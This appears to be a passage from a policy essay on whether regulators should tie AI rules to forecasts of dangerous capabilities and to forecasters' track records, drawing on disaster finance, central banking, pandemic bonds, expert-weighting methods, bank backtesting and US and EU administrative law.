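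A threshold of 31% would have missed the biological rating. Whether a rule acts also depends on whose forecasts it uses. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) showed 40% on the same question, based on nine forecasters, while another Metaculus listing of it showed 10%, though the figures may come from different dates. A rule with a 30% threshold would have acted on the first forecast but not the second.

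Even a trigger that fired might not have left enough time to build safeguards. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with the High safeguards on July 17, just under six months after the survey closed. A safeguard that takes nine months to build would have been about three months late if work had begun when the survey closed. The survey's questions on cybersecurity and autonomy gave even less warning, because OpenAI raised both ratings before it revised its policy in April.

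The back-test also depends on how people resolved the question. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the biological question as ambiguous, because OpenAI's new policy tracked this risk differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* later counted it as a yes. Companies that had paid for safeguards under a real rule might have challenged such a change in court.

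The larger problem is that both results happened, so anyone who chooses a threshold afterwards can pick 2% and catch both. If forecasts of 2.3% were well calibrated, a rule that acted on them would give about 42 false alarms for every correct one. AI forecasts have often been too low, so the true number may be smaller, but two successes aren't enough to estimate how much smaller.

The median forecasts for SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025 and for the success rate of novices with AI in Active Site's trial were both too high. A rule set to act at a 30% probability of an 85% score on the benchmark, or of a 20% success rate in the trial, would probably have caused a false alarm, since neither result occurred.

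The test is also unfair to forecasters because those in the 2022 tournament could not revise their answers after it ended, while a standing panel could have raised its forecast as models improved at mathematics. In a fairer test, the regulator would pre-register the rule as well as the predictions, fixing the threshold, the panel and the full list of questions in advance, and then count the hits, misses and false alarms.

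### Aid that arrives before the flood

Humanitarian agencies have tied money to forecasts for years. Under forecast-based financing, the Red Cross and its partners decide in advance how much money to release and at what forecast threshold. The German Red Cross's *What is Forecast-based Financing?* explains that a written protocol also assigns everyone's role. When the forecast reaches the threshold, the money goes out and staff carry out the plan without debating whether to act.

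That debate can do great harm. Before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia, forecasters gave 11 months of early warnings. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that, during several months of urgent warnings, donors had provided only 47% of the money requested. Within two months of the famine declaration, funding had exceeded the original request, but by then conditions had worsened so much that the appeal nearly doubled.

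Early action has brought measurable benefits. In 2008, the Red Cross office in West Africa bought supplies after a seasonal forecast of heavy rain, and when floods came, they were available in about two days instead of about 40. Madhav and colleagues also point to growing evidence that responding early to disasters improves people's welfare.

The UK's experience shows why planning in advance matters. In the areas studied, flooding followed nine of 36 advisories, or 25%. By the formula, responders should have taken any action that cost less than a quarter of the loss it would avert. But they said that if fewer than 70% of alerts were correct, they could do little beyond raising awareness. Although 86% found the alerts useful, only 59% took any action after an advisory.

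The German Red Cross funded pilots in Uganda and Togo, with €100,000 and €50,000 set aside for early action. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues expected the net benefit to become clear only in the long term, as hits and false alarms accumulated. They warned that procedures from one area are unlikely to work elsewhere without changes.

PreventionWeb's *Trigger for early action* describes how the German Red Cross in Bangladesh reviewed the available information, defined a dangerous flood level, assessed the accuracy of the forecasts and only then chose a trigger. Flood forecasts can be checked against many outcomes because floods return to the same rivers and a gauge can measure them in the same way for decades. An AI regulator could already review the available information and define a dangerous level of capability. It could also assess forecasts of test scores, because companies release new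 models often enough to provide many results. But no comparable record exists for forecasts of whether novices can make a weapon with a model's help, and the first time a model passes that test is a one-time event.

A Peruvian insurance policy paid out according to sea surface temperatures in November and December, which predict floods from February to April, so payouts didn't depend on anyone's judgment. The AI equivalent is a buffer based on METR's time horizon. However, Peru's insurers could study how ocean temperatures had affected past floods, while nobody has yet observed what time horizon corresponds to a serious biological threat.

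### Interest rates tied to projected inflation

The US Federal Reserve has also based a policy partly on a forecast. In December 2012, it announced that it expected to keep its main interest rate near zero at least as long as the observed unemployment rate was above 6.5%, inflation one to two years ahead was forecast to be no more than 2.5%, and people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable (Federal Reserve, 2012).

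Breaching one of these limits would allow the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates but would not require it to. The Federal Reserve (2013) explained the following month that it would also consider other information, including further measures of the labor market and financial developments. Unemployment fell below 6.5% in spring 2014, but the Federal Reserve did not raise its rate until December 2015. In December 2012, 13 of its 19 policymakers had already thought the first increase should come in 2015.

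An AI rule could borrow the phrase "at least as long as". For example, safeguards might stay in place at least as long as a panel saw a 5% or greater chance that a model would pass the test within a year. The regulator could keep them for longer, and companies would know the earliest point at which the duty might end. The forecast would prevent a hasty repeal but would not impose a new duty.

The Federal Reserve had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. Government statisticians publish inflation and unemployment figures every month using methods that change slowly, and economists have decades of past forecasts to check. If a projection is wrong, the central bank can change its guidance within weeks. An AI regulator would depend on tests that may become too easy within a year. If it acted too late, it could not retrieve a model whose weights were already public.

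The 2012 statement did not specify whose inflation projection counted, so the Federal Reserve could decide for itself whether its condition had been met. Anthropic's "observe or expect" clause gives the company similar freedom. A central bank at least has a public duty to control inflation, while Anthropic would be deciding whether to impose burdens on itself.

### Budget rules and optimistic finance ministries

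Governments often have to show that their planned budgets will meet a limit on borrowing. They rely on forecasts of growth and tax revenue to show this, so a finance ministry that forecasts faster growth can plan to spend more without appearing to exceed the limit.

The economist Jeffrey Frankel examined this problem in 2011 using official forecasts from 33 countries. The forecasts of growth and budget balances were too optimistic on average, and more so during booms and at a three-year horizon. The bias was even greater in countries bound by the euro area's budget rules. The rules gave governments another reason to be optimistic, since issuing a favorable forecast was easier than cutting spending.

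Chile largely avoided this bias by having independent experts estimate the economy's trend growth and the long-term price of copper, a major source of government revenue. The government uses these estimates to work out how much it may spend. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms. The UK has gone further since 2010 by having an independent office produce the official forecasts.

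Government budget forecasts are the closest real analogue to companies forecasting their own dangerous capabilities. In both cases, an unfavorable forecast is bad for the forecaster. Experience with budgets shows that this can bias forecasts across many countries, and that an independent panel can help. However, Frankel could measure the bias because governments publish comparable forecasts every year and the results follow soon afterwards. Companies would have to file comparable predictions for several years before anyone could measure their bias in the same way.

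Chile's panels also estimate quantities that outsiders can study as well as the government can, such as the price of copper. An AI panel would depend on companies for the results of unreleased models, so an outside forecast would solve less of the problem than it does in Chile.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show what can go wrong with observed triggers. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the bank set up a fund to send money quickly to poor countries during outbreaks. One part held donors' cash, which a committee could release at its discretion. The other part provided up to $425 million in insurance, mostly through bonds. Investors earned interest and an insurance premium, but lost some or all of their money if an outbreak met preset conditions.

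In 2017, the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, promised money for Ebola "with the first case". But the insurance had much stricter conditions, which Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) reports were set out in a 386-page prospectus. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these requirements:

- At least 250 cases overall, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank support
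- At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- Laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- Exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries, as calculated by an outside company

COVID-19 first met the growth condition on March 31, 2020, but the outside company also needed data from the following week and did not report until April 17 that all the conditions had been met. Ten days later, the bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, and it finished transferring the money by September 30. The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums, but it came too late to help contain the outbreak.

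The bank pointed out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the trigger fired. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, replies that those 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, so there were much earlier signs of a severe international crisis. He attributes much of the delay to the growth condition, which used 12 weeks of case reports because early figures are erratic. The condition might also have prevented the bonds from paying out at all if the number of new cases had followed a slightly different path.

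The insurance showed a different weakness when it paid nothing for the Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019. A World Bank official told Strohecker, a journalist, that payouts required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. The cash fund, which had no such condition, provided $61.4 million.

The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) criticized the scheme as slow and complicated. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020. Devex's opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued that the bank should have improved the scheme instead of abandoning it.

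Replacing the observed trigger with a forecast would have solved some of these problems and created others. Madhav and colleagues argue that a good trigger is simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. A panel's 30% forecast can be simple and agreed in advance, and anyone can verify that the panel gave it, but nobody can verify on that day that 30% is right. Investors would probably have demanded a higher premium if their money had depended on a panel's opinion. Madhav and colleagues also warn that officials may become more or less willing to declare an emergency if doing so releases money.

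Pandemics are rare, but the bonds' designers could use data from many smaller outbreaks, and health agencies around the world count cases and deaths in broadly similar ways. The designers still chose a trigger that was too slow. AI has less history and less stable measures, so requiring many conditions to be met before declaring that a capability has arrived could cause a similar delay.

The World Bank's smaller cash fund could respond to weak evidence because its committee used discretion, while its larger insurance fund needed conditions that investors could check. An AI rule could similarly use a forecast to start testing and preparation, which cost relatively little, and require a test result before imposing the most expensive duties. Those duties would still come late unless the preparation included the safeguards that take longest to build.

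## Whether a track record should count in regulatory decisions

Officials who can act on weak evidence still have to decide whose warnings to believe. AI companies, academics and campaigners all make confident claims about the next models. Unlike a job title or a list of publications, a record of scored predictions shows how often that confidence was justified.

In other fields, experts' confidence has often been a poor guide to their accuracy. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 studies in which established experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields. Of about 320 experts, only 87 gave ranges that fitted the true values well enough to pass a standard statistical test. About a third did so badly that a well-calibrated expert would do as badly less than once in 10,000 tries. Colson and Cooke also report that experts' ratings of one another matched experience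 and publications but not accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters' track records also carry over from one year to the next in AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and they were still underestimating it in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. A regulator would have been right to give those superforecasters less weight after the first year.

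The argument also applies to companies, because a developer's safety assurances are weaker if it can't predict its own model's test results. Chan suggests that regulators could try to predict the results too, to check their own understanding of the models.

### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have given track records formal weight since the late 1980s, using a method that Roger Cooke developed and called the classical model. It works like this:

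1. An analyst writes about ten calibration questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
2. For each calibration question, and for each target question that the study is really about, every expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.
3. The analyst compares the true answers with the percentiles and calculates how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly. This probability is the expert's statistical accuracy.
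4. The analyst gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to the product. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.
6. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

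For example, an expert who gives ten 90% ranges should expect one true answer to fall outside them. A well-calibrated expert would have three or more misses about 7% of the time, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time. Very narrow ranges can't make up for being wrong, because statistical accuracy can differ between experts by a factor of thousands or more, while information scores typically differ by a factor of about three.

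Colson and Cooke illustrate the method with a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions on subjects such as fish catches, and the correct answers later appeared in government reports. The table shows results for three of the experts and for two ways of combining the judgments of all nine.

| | Statistical accuracy | Combined score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
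| Expert 6 | 0.454 | 0.124 | 65% |
| Expert 2 | 0.097 | 0.068 | 35% |
| Expert 9 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000005 | 0 |
| All nine, equal weights | 0.044 | 0.014 | – |
| All nine, performance weights | 0.928 | 0.240 | – |

Expert 9 had the highest information score on the target questions and the lowest statistical accuracy. Only experts 6 and 2 received any weight. Compared with weighting only those two, weighting all the experts equally gave similar central estimates but 90% ranges that were 34% wider on average.

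Colson and Cooke count more than 100 expert panels that have used the method. Scientists used it to advise the authorities on Montserrat after the island's volcano became active. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes more than 17 years of quantitative risk assessment there. The World Health Organization used the method to estimate the sources of foodborne disease. In 2017, the US National Academies recommended it for expert judgments used to calculate the social cost of carbon, an official estimate of the damage from emissions.

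An AI regulator could use unpublished test results as calibration questions for experts estimating a target such as the share of novices who could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Colson and Cooke say the ideal target is measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. The novices' success rate fits that description. But they note that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on human behavior, as the number of actual attacks would.

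### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights on the calibration questions in 31 of the 33 studies. This test is easy to pass because the analyst used the same questions to choose the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how well the method does on other questions and whether it gives experts a reason to report honestly. Cooke (2008) understood Clemen to believe that performance weights had no significant advantage on other questions.

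Performance weights are hard to test directly because researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions. They did so in two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. Instead, they set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 newer studies. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, performance weights would do at least this well about once in 1,500 tries. This is good evidence that the advantage carries over to similar questions, though not that it carries over to very different ones.

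The answer to Clemen's question about honesty is less reassuring, because the scoring rule behind the weights is strictly proper only for large sets of questions, and most of the studies used about ten. Under a strictly proper rule, experts maximize their expected score only by reporting what they believe.

Researchers who combine economic forecasts have often found that simple averages do about as well as weights based on past performance. When forecasters are similarly accurate, even the best weights help little, and misjudged weights can do harm. For example, if two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2, the best weights, 55% and 45%, give an average with a variance of 0.545, compared with 0.55 for equal weights. If a lucky streak leads the analyst to choose 70% and 30% instead, the variance rises to 0.598. But if the forecasters' variances are 1 and 9, the best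 weights reduce the variance of the average from 2.5 to 0.9.

Weighting experts by their past performance helps most when some perform much better than others, as they did in Colson and Cooke's studies. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in the 2022 tournament, so a regulator that had already chosen proven forecasters might gain little from weighting them and would gain more by leaving out the weakest.

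The way forecasts are averaged matters too. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several methods with a simple average of the experts' medians. Averaging the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights, then taking the median, improved predictions by 29%. Weighting the distributions by the experts' performance improved predictions by 58%, so a regulator could get half of that gain without ranking the experts.

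Performance weighting can also leave very few experts in the final forecast. In 15 of the 33 studies, the version that gives each expert one fixed weight for all questions relied on a single person. That may be acceptable in a scientific estimate, but a company facing a costly rule would object that one person had triggered it.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation for any of the risks.

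This result is weaker than it looks, because the few questions that had resolved measured each person's skill imprecisely, which makes real correlations look smaller. If 30% of the variation in scores reflected skill and the rest luck, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as about 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The tournament could therefore have missed a modest relationship, though probably not a strong one.

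The result also concerns risks by 2100, while a capability trigger needs forecasts for the next year or two, where past accuracy is more likely to be relevant. But Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting harms either. Superforecasters, for example, did worse than experts at predicting AI benchmark results but best at predicting the results of Active Site's laboratory trial.

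It is best to score forecasters on questions closely related to the danger a rule addresses. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, and that experts' scores on these questions do not predict their performance in their own field. Chan similarly warns that a developer that understands how its model behaves in one use may not understand how it behaves in another. For a rule on biological weapons, the most useful record would cover predictions about laboratory trials with novices. That record would stay short for years, but it could still reveal which forecasters were badly wrong.

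### The objection to probabilities of extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that some forecasts should not be used in policy at all. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to them, and that a probability has no authority without a sound method behind it. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have no comparable past events or reliable theory to use, so they have to guess.

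Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record cannot show who is right, because scores barely penalize people who overestimate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

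These figures depend on the setup. If both forecasters answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out, and the lead reaches two standard errors under the Brier score after about 120,000 questions. If all the questions are about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,200 are enough. Detecting a large overestimate can take even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because accurate forecasts would have only about a 5% chance of producing that result.

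Regulators can therefore detect overestimates of rare events if they have hundreds of events similar to the one they fear. For extinction they have none, so the lack of comparable events is the more serious problem. Even Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who want to improve forecasts of existential risk, concede in a 2022 report that the subject suits forecasting tournaments badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

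Hickman (2024), who was working at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI should lose some credibility when they dismiss its dangers. She also thinks probabilities are useful for events without clear precedents. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by January 28 and 70% by February 11, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24. This is only one successful forecast, and wars have far more precedents than extinction does.

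Hickman also suggests recording how forecasts would change after a warning event. In her example, a skeptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000. A regulator that asked for all three numbers could catch mistakes like this without waiting for a disaster.

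Opponents of restrictions rely on predictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but they give no probability. They would reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. This principle is reasonable for severe restrictions, but it gives little reason to avoid a review or an extra test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a rule that pauses development when the forecast risk of extinction passes 10%, as Abaluck suggests, but much weaker against a rule based on a capability prediction, such as the result of a laboratory test. They accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill, and they think such forecasts can inform lower-stakes policies. But they worry that the milestones may mean little. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance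 of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

### RAND's preference for demonstrated capabilities

Sarma and colleagues take a middle position in their 2026 report for RAND. They recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They argue that security measures should depend mainly on capabilities that models have demonstrated, because a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it.

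They do want explicit triggers for reassessing policy, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Neither trigger would bring a restriction into force. At the current rate of doubling, the longest time horizon METR has measured would grow from November's 27 hours to 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six months. A government that adopted the first trigger should therefore start planning its reassessment now.

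Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires". They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and many hard benchmarks without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. Thresholds are difficult to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on the circumstances.

However, this history is weak evidence against binding triggers, because no law required governments to respond to those milestones. It may even support such triggers, since officials who are free to reconsider at each milestone can keep putting off a decision. The point about specifying thresholds is stronger, because tests have gone out of date quickly.

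Waiting for demonstrations also brings back the problem of late warnings. Sarma and colleagues partly address this by advising security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and to evaluate models before release. That advice requires a forecast, since someone has to decide which timelines are plausible.

### Whether an agency can hand a trigger to a panel or a market

US law allows Congress to make a legal obligation depend on a later finding. In *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which the president adjusted tariffs after finding that domestic and foreign production costs differed. The Court required Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the decision. A law that named the capability, the panel and the probability would be more specific than many that courts have upheld.

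Relying on private panels may raise a further problem, because the Supreme Court has limited the regulatory power that private parties can hold. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let most of the coal industry impose wages and hours on the rest. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld an arrangement that resembles a forecast trigger. Each quarter, a private company projects the cost of subsidies for phone and internet service, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projection to set what telecom companies must pay. The figures take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The court accepted this because the company plays an advisory role and the commission keeps control.

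An AI law could copy this design by giving the regulator two weeks to reject a panel's forecast. An agency acting on its own initiative would struggle to make the panel's decision final. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies may take advice from outsiders but may not hand them decisions without authority from Congress. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so an agency could not count on them to accept that an old statute covers forecasts.

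A market price could also serve as a trigger. Federal law already ties the interest on unpaid court judgments to the yield on one-year Treasury securities. Someone who owes that interest can't move the Treasury market, but an AI company or its competitor might be able to move a small prediction market. A court might see such a trigger as giving private companies power over their rivals, as in the coal case.

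The EU is stricter about handing discretion to outsiders. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice annulled a payment demand against a steel company because private bodies had too much discretion over the underlying levy. In a 2014 case about short selling, the court let an EU agency use emergency powers because the law set precise limits and courts could review its decisions. A European panel could therefore supply a forecast, but the Commission would probably have to decide.

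The EU AI Act already lets its scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission then decides whether to use its powers. However, an alert about danger must concern a concrete, identifiable risk from a general-purpose model, so a forecast about a model that nobody has trained would be hard to justify as grounds for one.

### Giving reasons and contesting a forecast

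A US agency must explain how the evidence led to its decision. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), when it overturned the repeal of a car safety rule. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, decided the same month, the Court said that courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. An agency would probably need to do more than report that the panel's forecast had reached 31%. It could cite the panel's track record on similar questions, so a track record can be legally useful even when it is too short to prove much statistically.

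A regulator could find secrecy harder to defend. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent back a pollution standard partly because the government had not disclosed its test data in time for companies to respond. A regulator can protect trade secrets, but a company would object to a restriction based on an AI evaluator's sealed explanation. Advisory committees set up by US agencies must also generally have balanced membership and hold open meetings, and open meetings would make it difficult to discuss unreleased models.

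A company that contests a 30% forecast could argue that the panel broke its own procedure, ignored important evidence, had a conflict of interest or had no relevant track record. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court let ranchers challenge an official opinion that an irrigation project would probably endanger two species of fish, because the opinion had legal consequences even though it was formally advisory. By the same reasoning, companies could probably challenge a government panel's forecast if the forecast triggered legal duties. If the panel were private, they would more likely have to challenge the agency's order.

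EU law similarly requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. Before taking a measure against a company, the Commission must generally hear the company and let it see the file. If the Commission has designated a provider's model as posing systemic risk, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The most relevant European judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), about a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The court upheld the ban even though a scientific committee had not found enough evidence of an immediate risk. It held that authorities may act before a risk is proven, but not on conjecture alone, and that if they reject their experts' opinion, they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. A forecast based on test results would have a good chance of meeting this standard, but an unexplained guess about extinction probably would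 not.

### Four uses that need different levels of accuracy

A regulator can give forecasts and track records more or less influence, depending on what happens if they are wrong.

| Use | What has to be accurate | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Setting review dates | Rough timing | An early or late review |
| Choosing what to test | The order of the risks | Money spent on the wrong test |
| Adjusting scrutiny of a developer | The difference between good and very poor predictions | Unfair burdens, or too little oversight |
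| Firing a binding restriction | The probability itself, near the threshold | Large costs for companies, or an unprotected public |

Regulators need the least evidence of a panel's past accuracy when they use its forecasts only to set review dates. If the panel expects a capability in 12 months, the regulator can schedule a review in six and lose little if the forecast is wrong. Forecasters have often expected AI advances later than they came, so the law should also set a deadline for the review, whatever the panel predicts.

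When a regulator chooses what to test, only the order of the forecasts matters. Suppose a panel gives a 20% chance to a dangerous hacking ability and 5% to a biological one, and the true chances are 40% and 10%. The panel is badly calibrated, but it still ranks the two tests correctly if both dangers are equally serious. Underestimating one field much more than others, as forecasters did with hacking in 2025, is a worse problem. The regulator should therefore spend part of its budget on tests that the panel considers unimportant.

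Bank supervisors already adjust their scrutiny according to how accurate a bank's past predictions were. A bank that uses its own model to set capital for trading risks makes a daily estimate of the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, an international standard for bank supervision, sorts banks by how many times their losses exceeded the estimate over the last 250 trading days. A bank with four or fewer such days is in the green zone, and the multiplier used to calculate its required capital is 1.5. Five to nine days put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises with each additional day from 1.70 to 1.92. At ten or more, it is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may forbid it to use the model.

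If the days are independent, an accurate model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years and ten or more in about one year in 4,000. But a model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should is still placed in the green zone in about 44% of years. The Saudi central bank's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones* explains that the Basel Committee rejected a single threshold because of such limitations. The amber zone covers results that could come from either an accurate or an inaccurate model.

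Two other features of the bank rules would suit AI. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by failing to report. Banks also have a reason not to exaggerate their risks, because higher estimates require them to hold more capital. An AI regulator could get a similar effect by requiring stronger safeguards whenever a developer predicts a more capable model.

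AI developers would produce far fewer independent results than 250 a year, since one strong model can exceed every prediction at once. A regulator should therefore count surprising models as well as surprising test results, and respond first with more testing. A developer whose predictions were repeatedly and badly wrong could then face closer monitoring.

A binding restriction needs a much stronger track record. The panel's probabilities have to be accurate around the chosen threshold, on questions about the danger itself, and stay accurate once companies have money at stake. The agency also has to defend its reliance on them in court. No panel yet has such a record for dangerous AI capabilities. A legislature could still decide that the danger justifies acting without one, but it would be relying on its own judgment about the risk, with little support from the panel's past scores.
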